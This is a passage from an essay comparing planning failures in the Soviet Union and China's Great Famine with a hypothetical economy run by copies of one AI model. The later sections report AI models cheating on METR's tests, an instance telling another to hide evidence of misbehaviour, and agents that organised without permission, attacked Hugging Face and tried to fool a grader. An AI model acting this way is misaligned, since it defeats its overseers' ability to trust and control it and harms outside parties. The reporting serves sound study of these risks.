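Kung and Chen found that provinces led by alternate members of the Central Committee collected about 3 percent more grain beyond the normal level than provinces led by full members, and had about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. They attributed about 17 percent of the excess death rate to political rank. This would support the incentive explanation, and would suggest that leaders acted more from hope of promotion than from fear, since full members also had posts to lose.

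The finding is no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review, which published it, has since issued an Expression of Concern, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), warning that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable. The notice refers readers to two later articles that examine the errors, one by Kung himself and one by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao.

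Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again by comparing officials whose party rank was just above or just below the line between full and alternate members. These officials were probably similar in other ways, so a gap between them is better evidence that rank mattered. Kung found a large gap in procurement near the line. But there were fewer than thirty provinces, so few leaders can have been close to it, and Kung had also co-written the original study.

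Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, trace some of the damage to the central government's grain targets. From 1958 it gave most counties a yield target based on their location. All the targets seem to have been unrealistically high, but some were higher than others. Liu and Zhou compared neighboring counties with different targets, which should have had similar soil and weather, and found that the targets led to excessive procurement and famine.

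This study supports the incentive explanation in a different way, because the pressure came from above. A county that received an impossible target also learned which answer its superiors wanted. The centre therefore learned little from the county's false report beyond what it had already told the county.

### Famine without any lies

Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared offer an explanation that does not depend on officials being dishonest. In an early version of *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, they report that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive. Regions that produced more food per person also had higher death rates that year, which is the opposite of what usually happens in a famine.

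One explanation for this pattern is the way the state set quotas. It estimated each region's harvest in advance, took a larger share from the more productive regions, and could not easily collect new information or respond to it. For example, if the state expects 400 kilograms per person in one region and 250 in another, and wants to leave 220 in each, it sets quotas of 180 and 30. If both harvests turn out 20 percent smaller than expected, the first region has 320 kilograms per person, gives up 180 and keeps 140. The second has 200, gives up 30 and keeps 170. The more productive region is left with less food per person, even though nobody misreported the harvest.

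This is an information problem by the shared-goal test, because officials who cared only about feeding people would still have made the mistake if news of the harvest had reached them too late.

Fan and colleagues object that the system had adjusted to harvests well enough before. When floods ruined harvests along the Yangtze in 1954, the state cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent the province 0.45 million tons from elsewhere. In every year from 1954 to 1958, a province whose harvest was 100 tons smaller typically delivered 24 to 31 tons less. This relationship disappeared in 1959 and 1960 and returned in 1961. They conclude that quotas did not respond to harvests in those two years because the centre had false figures.

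But a flood is easier to see than a slightly poorer harvest in every province, and it leaves other regions with grain to spare. A system that coped with the floods of 1954 could still have been too slow to respond to a nationwide decline.

### Who knew about the famine?

Fan and colleagues inferred what Beijing and the provinces knew from what each did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. If only one level of government helped the worst-hit provinces, that level probably knew about the shortage.

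Fan and colleagues used figures for each province from 1954 to 1966. In 1956, a province whose harvest was 100 tons below normal sent about 29 tons less to other places. With the same shortfall, a province sent about 4 tons more in 1959 and about 4 tons less in 1960, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. Provincial officials did respond to shortfalls, selling back about 15 extra tons in 1959 and 11 in 1960. The results were similar when the famine was measured by deaths or by the number of babies who survived, except that the worst-hit provinces then often sent significantly more grain away in 1959.

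This fits an account in which provincial officials knew about bad harvests and Beijing did not. But the system introduced in 1958 also based provincial transfers on 1957 levels. Transfers fixed this way would not respond to a bad harvest even if Beijing knew about it, so the test does not fully separate the effect of false reports from that of the rigid quotas that Meng and colleagues blame.

The test also assumes that the centre would have helped if it had known, but some historians disagree. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter writes that Mao received many reports of the horror and pushed for more grain anyway. At a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, Mao ordered the party to procure up to a third of the available grain. In *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, Zhou Xun (2016) concludes from Chinese archives that the failure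 of the Great Leap was soon evident and that officials deliberately ignored it.

The order for a third of the grain does not prove that Mao knew. If he believed in Tan's 375 million tons, he would have expected 250 million tons to remain in the countryside, more than the entire real harvest. The minutes also record him saying it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Historians dispute whether he meant this literally or was arguing for fewer industrial projects.

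Fan and colleagues themselves mention warnings that reached Beijing. In 1959 a few local officials reported shortages, and the centre told them to find a solution themselves. Some months later the officials reported that the problem was under control, when it was getting worse. The leaders therefore had reason to suspect a famine, though they probably did not know its size until late 1960, and an honest report would have helped only if they had wanted to act on it.

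### How much of the disaster came from false figures?

Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward* (2005), attribute 61 percent of the fall in grain output to the combined effect of diverting farm resources to industry and excessive procurement, which left peasants too hungry to work well. An earlier draft of the study, An, Li and Yang's *China's Great Leap* (2001), attributed 52 percent to procurement and 29 percent to diversion, a total about 20 points higher. Both versions attribute most of the decline to these two policies, but the exact shares depend heavily on the method.

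These percentages describe the fall in output, not the deaths. Kasahara and Li estimate from county-level data that grain exports account for 12 percent of the deaths, and the rise in procurement rates between 1957 and 1959 for about 60 percent.

None of these shares measures the part due to lies. The government diverted workers to industry because it expected collective farming to raise yields, and it expected this before officials reported false harvests in 1958. The false reports then encouraged it to go further. Li and Yang call the disaster a failure of central planning, which fits the information explanation if the planners made an honest mistake. But by 1958 Mao had punished the colleagues who advised caution, which made the mistake harder to correct.

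### Ambition, fear and belief

Officials sent in false figures for different reasons. Some hoped for promotion. Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter of the Great Leap, rose to the Politburo in 1958 while more cautious leaders lost their posts. The race to report ever higher yields also looks like a contest for attention, which officials who cared only about feeding people would not have entered.

Other officials lied from fear. Xue Muqiao, who headed the national statistics bureau, later wrote that he had advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the true figures in case the centre asked for them. This is unusually direct evidence that people with accurate numbers sent false ones. The provincial officials who secretly sold grain back to villages also knew the truth. They shared the goal of feeding people but did not trust Mao to respond sensibly to bad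 news. Stalin's army inspectors hid late deliveries for a similar reason.

A third group believed the claims. Chen Yun thought the provincial officials he met in Henan believed the communes' false reports. The best evidence that top leaders believed the claims is the decision to plant less grain. A leader who wanted more grain and knew it was scarce would have had no reason to do this, whatever he thought of the peasants.

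Belief in the campaign probably also made people less willing to check the figures. The party treated caution as a political fault, so weighing a harvest meant showing doubt about the campaign. Mao knew some of the record harvests were false but thought competing to set records raised morale. Economists have shown that a superior who expects flattery can discount it and avoid being systematically misled. Mao and Tan did discount it, but far too little, and Fan and colleagues suggest this was because of wishful thinking.

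The evidence that zeal weakened checking is suggestive at best. Nobody measured how sincerely officials believed in the Great Leap, and they would have filed the same reports out of fear as out of conviction. The government had also closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage, and it controlled the newspapers. Those measures and the fear of punishment might have been enough to hide the famine even if nobody had believed the claims. According to ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever*, most peasants and some officials recognised at the time that the disaster was largely man-made.

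Grain exports raised death rates less in counties with more party members and in counties near railways. This suggests that provincial governments could verify a shortage more easily where they had more members on the spot. If zeal had been the main reason the famine stayed hidden, counties with more party members should have fared worse, though membership is a crude measure of zeal because many people joined to advance their careers.

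## Which failures would vanish if every manager were a copy with the same goal?

In 1959, a Chinese official who had no post to lose and wanted only to feed the country would have told Beijing the true size of the harvest, as long as he trusted Beijing to act on it sensibly. Suppose that copies of one AI model held every job in a planned economy, from mill director to head of Gosplan, and that they all wanted the same overall result and knew the others did too. Whether real copies would be like this is a separate question.

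### Why copies might cooperate better than people

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, discussed software that would reproduce a particular person's brain, which nobody has yet built. The owner of such a program could save it and test its loyalties in staged situations. Every copy started from that save would begin with the same motives. Their motives might diverge with experience, so Shulman suggested deleting each copy after a short period of work and starting a fresh one. Copies of one saved mind could then staff a whole bureaucracy, army or police force.

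The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). Large human organisations lose some of the advantages of size because their members pursue their own interests, but the parts of an AI system need not have separate interests. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing all of Google's 30,000 middle managers. He thinks such a firm would have no principal–agent problem among its staff and almost no miscommunication, though he is only 25 percent sure that his sketch is roughly right.

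Patel's first claim follows from a shared goal, but the second depends on how well copies can pass on what they know.

A shared goal would also save money. In Myerson's example, society lost 40 on a project because it had to pay the manager to stay diligent. A copy that cared only about the project would stay diligent without that pay, so society would gain 20 instead.

The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), pointing out that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. For example, suppose ten steel mills hear at the same moment that a tractor works needs 100 tons of steel. If the copies running the mills reason identically, each sends 100 tons and 1,000 arrive. They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to send a tenth each, but they would have to know how many mills had heard the news.

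Hanson also doubted that anyone could easily merge copies that had adapted to different jobs. This is a problem for Shulman's method of keeping loyalties fixed, because if a fresh copy took over a steel mill every morning, it would not recognise the sound of a failing furnace. Shulman would allow a new save after a copy had learned its job, but each mill would then need its own save, and a copy's goals might drift more the longer it spent learning.

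### The failures one by one

If the copies did share a goal and knew it, the Soviet failures would divide roughly as follows.

| Failure | What would vanish | What would remain | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet effect | Hiding capacity to keep next year's target low | Plans that carry old mistakes forward | Experiments in which players held back for their own gain; haphazard first allocations of vehicles |
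| Inflated requests | Asking for more in order to get an easy year or goods to barter | A reserve against late or wrong deliveries | The Ministry of Heavy Industry cut its request from 40,000 vehicles to 16,000 when challenged |
| Deliberate false reports | Nearly all of them | Honest errors, and measures that miss quality | Harrison's trial and party files; the aircraft factory that met its ruble target with poor work |
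| Rescue of failing projects | Projects whose managers knew from the start that they were poor | Projects that honest managers misjudged | Dewatripont and Maskin's model; the kibbutz debts of the 1980s |
| Departmental conflict | Fighting for steel that another branch needs more | Not knowing that another branch needs it more | Kaganovich demanded more for the railways once he ran them; specialised regions grew more slowly under the councils |
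| Late or missing data | Figures that people withheld or delayed on purpose | Slow reports, unrecorded facts and outdated norms | The ministries' secrecy; the computer programme |
| Computation | Little, apart from corrections for lies | Hard problems with indivisible goods | Nisan and Segal's proof |
| Overload at the top | Decisions that officials passed up to avoid blame | Rival claims that need someone to compare them | The Politburo's agendas |

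The evidence is strongest for false reports and inflated requests, where the files show people hiding what they knew. It is weaker for the ratchet effect, because players in the experiments had no reason to care about the planner's result. The claim that copies would stop hiding capacity is therefore based on theory.

Departmental conflict is the hardest failure to judge. A copy that ran the railways would see worn rails every day and might sincerely ask for too much steel. It would withdraw the request if it learned of a better use for the steel, but someone would have to tell it.

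Some of what remains, such as the reserves, would probably shrink too. Better information would also be more useful, as it was in the coal example once the directors were honest. If the ministry that cut the Barnaul Radio Factory's requests had known the factory was honest, it could have relied on the computer reports. Computers achieved little in the Soviet Union, but the same machines might have achieved a good deal with honest managers.

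### A bad goal, honestly pursued

Officials who cheated the plan sometimes protected people from it, like the Soviet village police who sheltered runaway workers and the Chinese officials who secretly sold grain back to villages. Copies with exactly the same goals as the leadership might not have protected these people.

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible. Acemoglu, who says the famine killed five million people, blames this use of information rather than a failure to calculate the right allocation. Historians still disagree about how far Stalin intended the deaths. But if Acemoglu is right, better data and more loyal officials would have made the famine worse.

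Shulman also saw the danger. He wrote that a government staffed by copies might have a copy watching every resident, and could use this power to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a totalitarian state permanent.

A shared goal can also do unintended harm, so it helps only if the people who set it choose the right result to aim for. Copies whose only goal was to meet Ryazan's meat pledge for 1959 would have told the truth, but they would also have slaughtered the breeding animals to meet it. Copies that wanted people to eat well over the next decade would have refused the pledge. Soviet planners found it difficult to choose the right result even for aircraft.

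Copies that want the same result, and not merely to obey orders, have reason to object to a foolish order that purely obedient copies would follow. But they may be wrong about which orders are foolish. Suppose the centre ordered the northern steel mill in the earlier example to send its steel to the southern tractor works. A copy that knew only about the tractor works next door might think the order was a mistake and keep the steel in the north, which would cost the country 10,000 rubles. The centre could prevent this by stating what the steel was worth in the south, which is much the same information a market price would convey.

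The copies might also agree with one another but not with the people they worked for. Patel notes that the principal–agent problem would become worse between AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and outside shareholders, who would know almost nothing. The ratchet effect could then reappear, because the managers might keep the shareholders' demands low by understating what the firm could do. Nobody inside the firm would have a reason to tell the shareholders. Bostrom similarly noted that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. The Soviet authorities probably learned of the false reports at the Chelyabinsk tank factory because its workers grumbled.

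### The same mistake in every office

Soviet inspectors often had reasons to keep quiet about what they found. A copy checking another copy's figures would have no such reasons, but it might make the same mistakes as the copy it was checking.

Suppose each checker wrongly approves a harvest estimate a fifth of the time, and the planner follows the majority. How much extra checkers help depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

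| Number of checkers | Errors are independent | Half of each checker's errors are common to all | All errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 100 | Almost never | 10% | 20% |

The entries show how often the majority is wrong. With 100 independent checkers, this happens less than once in a hundred billion cases. In the middle column, a shared problem, such as an outdated norm in a file they all use, misleads every checker at once in one case out of ten. In the other cases, each checker errs independently about one time in nine. Each is still wrong a fifth of the time overall, but adding checkers cannot bring the majority's error rate below 10 percent.

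A planner who did not know that the copies made the same errors would be worse off than one with a single checker. He would see 100 reports agree and treat the estimate as certain, although together they might give no more information than one.

Human officials also make these mistakes, as the Chinese leaders who believed in the record harvests did. But they had different careers and experiences, and a few of them, like Peng Dehuai, went to look for themselves and came back unconvinced. Copies that started from the same saved state and read the same reports would be less likely to include a dissenter. The risk comes from the copying that gave them the same goal, not from the goal itself, because people who share a goal can still think differently.

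Giving the copies different evidence would help, for example by sending some of them to weigh the grain. The planner could also use a differently trained model as a checker, but that model might not share the goal, so its second opinion would come with some risk of conflicting interests.

Independent judgement can also do harm when any one agent can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that if several agents care only about the common good, and each acts on its own judgement, they will take a risky step more often than they should. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose any of ten regional managers could build a dam that would harm the whole country, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten always reach the same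 judgement, the chance is 10 percent.

Identical copies are therefore safer than independent managers when any one of them can act alone, but less useful when they vote to check one another. Requiring majority approval for each dam would protect independent managers almost completely from mistaken projects, but it would not help identical copies, because they would all vote the same way.

### Could AI collect local knowledge?

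As the table shows, a shared goal would leave the problems of late and missing data largely unsolved, because it gives managers a reason to report what they know but not the means. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could supply the means, since it can read old records, learn skills from recordings of experienced workers and find patterns that nobody could list. Headquarters could then collect knowledge that once stayed in a shopkeeper's head and use AI to process much more of it.

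Their model includes a headquarters and local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. No contract can cover everything. A manager who owns her café keeps something even if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more reason to learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Headquarters, on the other hand, can get more out of the cafés by running them together. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to do better if

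λ > 1 + 3α,

where λ is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that value (before the multiplication) that a manager could obtain without headquarters. If α is 0.2, joint management has to raise the value by more than 60 percent.

This applies only if headquarters can own the manager's knowledge as well as her café. If it cannot, local ownership is always better in the model. Headquarters must also be able to use that knowledge. Suppose there are 100 similar cafés, α is still 0.2, and headquarters can attend to only 20 at a time. Central ownership is then certain to do better only if λ is above about 6. If AI lets headquarters attend to all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2.

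Local ownership has an advantage in this model because managers are selfish and work harder for what they own. Copies with the same goal would study the neighbourhood whoever owned the café, so this advantage would disappear. Hayek's reason for leaving decisions to the person on the spot, who knows the local conditions, would still apply to a copy until headquarters had that knowledge too.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes mainly from American retailing. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent.

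This is good evidence that headquarters can take over decisions that local managers used to make, but weaker evidence for central planning, because both companies bought and sold at market prices and could tell from their profits whether the system worked. Retailers also grew for other reasons, including mergers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several limits. AI learns less well from rare cases, and signals take time to travel, which is why a rover on Mars has to steer itself. Even machines cannot foresee everything, so some may need the right to act alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these limits to affect a smaller share of decisions as AI improves.

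Acemoglu had already objected that Hayek was writing about adaptation to change, and about knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics". The second point is less convincing than it was, because AI systems can now learn from conversations and video that no statistician could have put in a table. But news of last week's failed harvest still has to reach the planner in some form.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies directly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Its main example is a bank manager who talks to a business owner and senses that something is wrong with his request for more time to repay a loan. She could not list the clues that made her suspicious. A planner could train a model on recordings of such meetings, but someone would first have to decide what to record, and the crucial clue might be a handshake that nobody filmed. The manager also pays closer attention because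 her own reputation is at stake.

The article concedes that people once thought driving depended on the same kind of unspoken skill, and that cars now drive themselves. It argues that reading people is fundamentally different, but offers no test of this. The claim could be tested by comparing how often a model and an experienced manager correctly predict which borrowers will repay. The article's point about recording is stronger, because a planner cannot collect a fact whose importance nobody has noticed.

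Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, accepts that an unselfish planner with enough processing power could run an economy if the task were purely one of logic. He denies that it is, because much useful knowledge arises only when people act in a particular situation. He also argues that planning inside a company works only because outside markets supply prices. Patel, though far more optimistic about AI, expects even a giant automated firm to need profits and losses from a real market to keep its plans from drifting away from reality. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither AI nor a planning office can replace entrepreneurs who set their own goals and discover what customers want by competing to serve them.

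These objections apply mainly to a planner who collects everything in one place. Copies with the same goal would not need to do that. The bank manager could be a copy with years of experience in the town and the authority to decide on the loan. Her superiors would have no reason to fear that she was favouring a friend, so they could give her more freedom than a Soviet ministry dared to give its directors. She would still need to know what the money could earn elsewhere, which a human bank manager learns today from the interest rate.

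## Do copies of one AI model share a goal and pool what they know?

A bank could safely let a copy of an AI model decide on loans only if the copy pursued the bank's goals and passed on what it learned. Copies of one model start with the same *weights*, the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to a text. But each copy's responses also depend on its own instructions and on everything it has read since it started work.

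If a developer tells one copy to get as much steel as it can for a tractor works, and tells another to do the same for a mine, neither is told to care whether the other needs the steel more. Soviet ministers with the same politics fought for different branches for much the same reason. The copies might still share deeper traits, such as a disposition to be fair, and settle the matter sensibly if they talked.

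Training can also give copies separate goals. Developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If each run is scored separately, the model may learn to pursue the success of its own run. Similarly, each Soviet director wanted his own factory to meet its target. These goals were alike but could conflict, because steel that one director used to earn his bonus was unavailable to the others.

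### Passing the test without doing the task

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

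METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
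| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A Soviet ministry that discovered padded output reports had a similar difficulty, because removing the false output did not show how much the factory could have made honestly.

The comparison with Soviet managers has limits. A director who padded his report knew what the plan was for and what his bonus was worth. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may come from unclear instructions, though the score still misleads anyone who relies on it.

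OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is a bad sign for any plan to have copies inspect one another, though METR does not report whether the other instance complied. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open and that OpenAI had caught it. METR would worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, which might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a year with few cases in the Soviet party's fraud files could mean that there was little fraud or that it was well hidden.

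The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Two agents, one program

Agents that have no reason to deceive each other can still fail to work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. Each task gave two agents different features to add to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy and could read only its own feature's description, but could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. If the changes could not be merged, both agents failed, so neither could gain by blocking the merge.

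Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25 percent of the tasks. A single agent that had to build both features succeeded about twice as often.

On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Even with equally good coordination, some decline was likely if each extra agent added a feature that had to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, 68.6 percent for two would imply about 57 percent for three and 47 percent for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder, although 46 tasks is a small sample.

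The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet they succeeded no more often than agents that could not communicate. The messages helped them avoid editing the same lines. But two agents could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what values their code should use, and then their changes merged cleanly but the program still failed.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26 percent, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a question unanswered.

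The most common cause was that the agent received its partner's information in time but did not use it. This does not fit neatly under collecting, computing or timeliness. Hayek worried about getting knowledge to the person who needs it, but in these runs delivering it was not enough.

The broken promises look more like Soviet false reporting. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines of the program and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on the check, but the merged program did not contain it. The agent had nothing obvious to gain from the false claim, which would only make the pair fail. Agents that share a goal can make sincere reports that are wrong, so even a factory run by loyal copies would need someone to inspect the goods. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should send evidence with their claims, such as the pasted code.

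Cemri and colleagues (2025) catalogued such failures more broadly. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they examined more than 1,600 records of runs from seven systems for managing teams of agents and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into poor system design, trouble between agents and poor checking of results. They concluded that better models alone would not be enough, because an organisation of capable members can still fail if it is badly structured. What seems to be an earlier version of the study covered five systems and 150 tasks. It found that clearer roles and better direction were not enough either, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

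We cannot learn how common failures are from a catalogue of them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, classifies breakdowns using only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and some of the same breakdowns probably also occur in runs that succeed.

### Facts that nobody asked for

In CooperBench, each agent had a job that the other could not see. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) came closer to Hayek's problem in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* by giving each group of agents a single question and splitting the evidence among them.

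In one of their tasks, four agents had to choose between three places of refuge. All four knew that West City, across a bridge, had hotels ready, and that East Town, through a tunnel, had shelter and volunteers. They also knew that a mudslide had blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knew one fact that the others didn't. The first knew that the river was just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream was about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire had blocked the truck. The two facts about the river rule out the bridge only when combined. The right answer was North Hill, which still had a driveway.

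Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. Larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it. They failed because they settled on an answer based on what everyone already knew, without asking what the others might know.

People have the same weakness, but it was smaller on the three tasks where they were compared with GPT-4.1 agents. Human groups got 38.5 percent right after discussion, against 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts from the start. Groups of agents got 23.3 percent right after discussion, against 73.3 percent with all the facts.

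These tasks are harder than an ordinary meeting. Li and colleagues chose them so that the facts every agent had pointed to the wrong answer, and GPT-4.1 generated most of them. The agents also did not know that their information differed, whereas a copy running a steel mill would know that the copy at the tractor works had seen other things, and could ask. A simple set of discussion rules improved the results substantially, so part of the problem is easy to fix. But copies following such rules would still have to judge which of the thousands of facts about a steel mill were worth mentioning.

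### Where more agents helped

Some work divides well among agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents followed a coordinator, debated among themselves, or did both. Each team had roughly the same total computing budget as the single agent.

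| Task | Worst team against a single agent | Best team against a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game | −70% | −39% |

These are relative changes, so the 80.8 percent gain in financial analysis means the average score rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. Results on the sixth set, command-line work, were mixed.

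An analyst studying a merger can look at several kinds of evidence at once, so a team could divide them up. A single agent had to go through them one after another and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough. The game tasks had little work to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved the stone into place. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the actual work, although the first two jobs needed almost no work, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

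Checking the work also mattered. By one estimate, mistakes grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures are based on the extra computing that the mistakes seemed to cause, and are not failure rates. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

The equal budget makes this a fair test of whether a team uses computing power efficiently. It is less informative about a planner who could run a thousand copies and mainly wanted the work done sooner or better. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams building web applications, notes that earlier researchers attributed the limits of larger teams to redundant output, limited diversity and coordination overhead. Copies of one model are likely to have the first two problems, since similar agents tend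 to duplicate one another's work.

### Which of these results may not last

Most of these figures describe models from 2025. Ignoring a partner's plan looks like a lack of skill that training might fix. In some successful CooperBench runs, the agents divided the work sensibly without being told to, and Khatua and colleagues expect that training could make this reliable.

Better models may make teams less useful in other ways. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If that pattern holds, a single agent from each new generation will be able to do some work that used to need a team, though people will probably also give it harder work.

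Li and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that progress will solve everything, because neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups would combine their facts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently", through unreliability, from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals. More capable copies should be more reliable, but they would also be better at pursuing goals of their own. The same paper warns that a new model version can change how a whole system behaves, so a planner who upgraded every copy at once would have to test the organisation again. Copies of any version would still need a way to pass on what each of them has read.

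### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

In July 2026 a far larger group of agents organised itself without permission from OpenAI, the company running it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and, while looking for a way around them, discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had run the test on several models, but the main one involved was an unreleased internal model.

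The agents coordinated far better than the pairs in CooperBench. The agent that had started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of others and gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Many agents delegated parts of their assignments. The agents developed rules for reserving shared files and vetoing risky steps, and some began to sign their messages after one accidentally posted under another's name. METR believes the group reached several technical milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability would probably have missed.

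METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. It suggests that the agents, as instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, shared enough context to fill the gaps. This is only a guess, but if it is right, copies can pass on some knowledge in fewer words than human colleagues would need.

The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed shared files it had asked everyone to leave alone. METR could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By 13 July, when the study period ended, the agents had not found the general method of cheating they wanted.

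Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they concluded from a paper about the test that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Although OpenAI had not set up such a grader, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it. The attack grew out of their search for information about the grader.

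The agents pooled all the facts that any of them had found, but this did not correct their mistake about the grader. Pooling may have spread the mistake, since the notes that the first agent handed over included it. The agents did correct some other errors. When one of them wrongly predicted when their machines would next restart, others soon pointed this out. They could test that prediction by waiting, but an agent could normally test the grader only by submitting an answer, which ended its run. Chinese officials who believed in the record harvests of 1958 had less excuse, because they could have weighed the grain.

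### Did the agents want the same thing?

To learn why agents with different tasks worked together, METR examined the reasoning that 100 of them wrote as they worked. All 100 had joined the attack at its busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. The figures add up to more than 100 because an agent could have several motives.

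Nearly all the copies therefore had a reason to cooperate that came from their own task, since the same way of fooling the grader would have helped them all. The officials who padded Ryazan's meat figures also cooperated closely. Cooperation under such conditions is weak evidence of a shared goal.

But self-interest does not explain everything. METR noticed no agents trying to live off the others' work, and many shared discoveries that were of no use to their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, though most of these had little budget left or believed that the grader would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose. Agents with more to lose hesitated. One tried to delay a promised experiment by two hours, and apparently agreed to run it after another agent pressed it to keep its word. Another removed its experiment just before submitting, because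 the risk to its own score seemed too high for what the group would learn.

These agents seem to have cared about both the group and their own scores, since they volunteered but still counted their own scores separately. Kibbutz members similarly worked hard for the community but worried about their own prospects.

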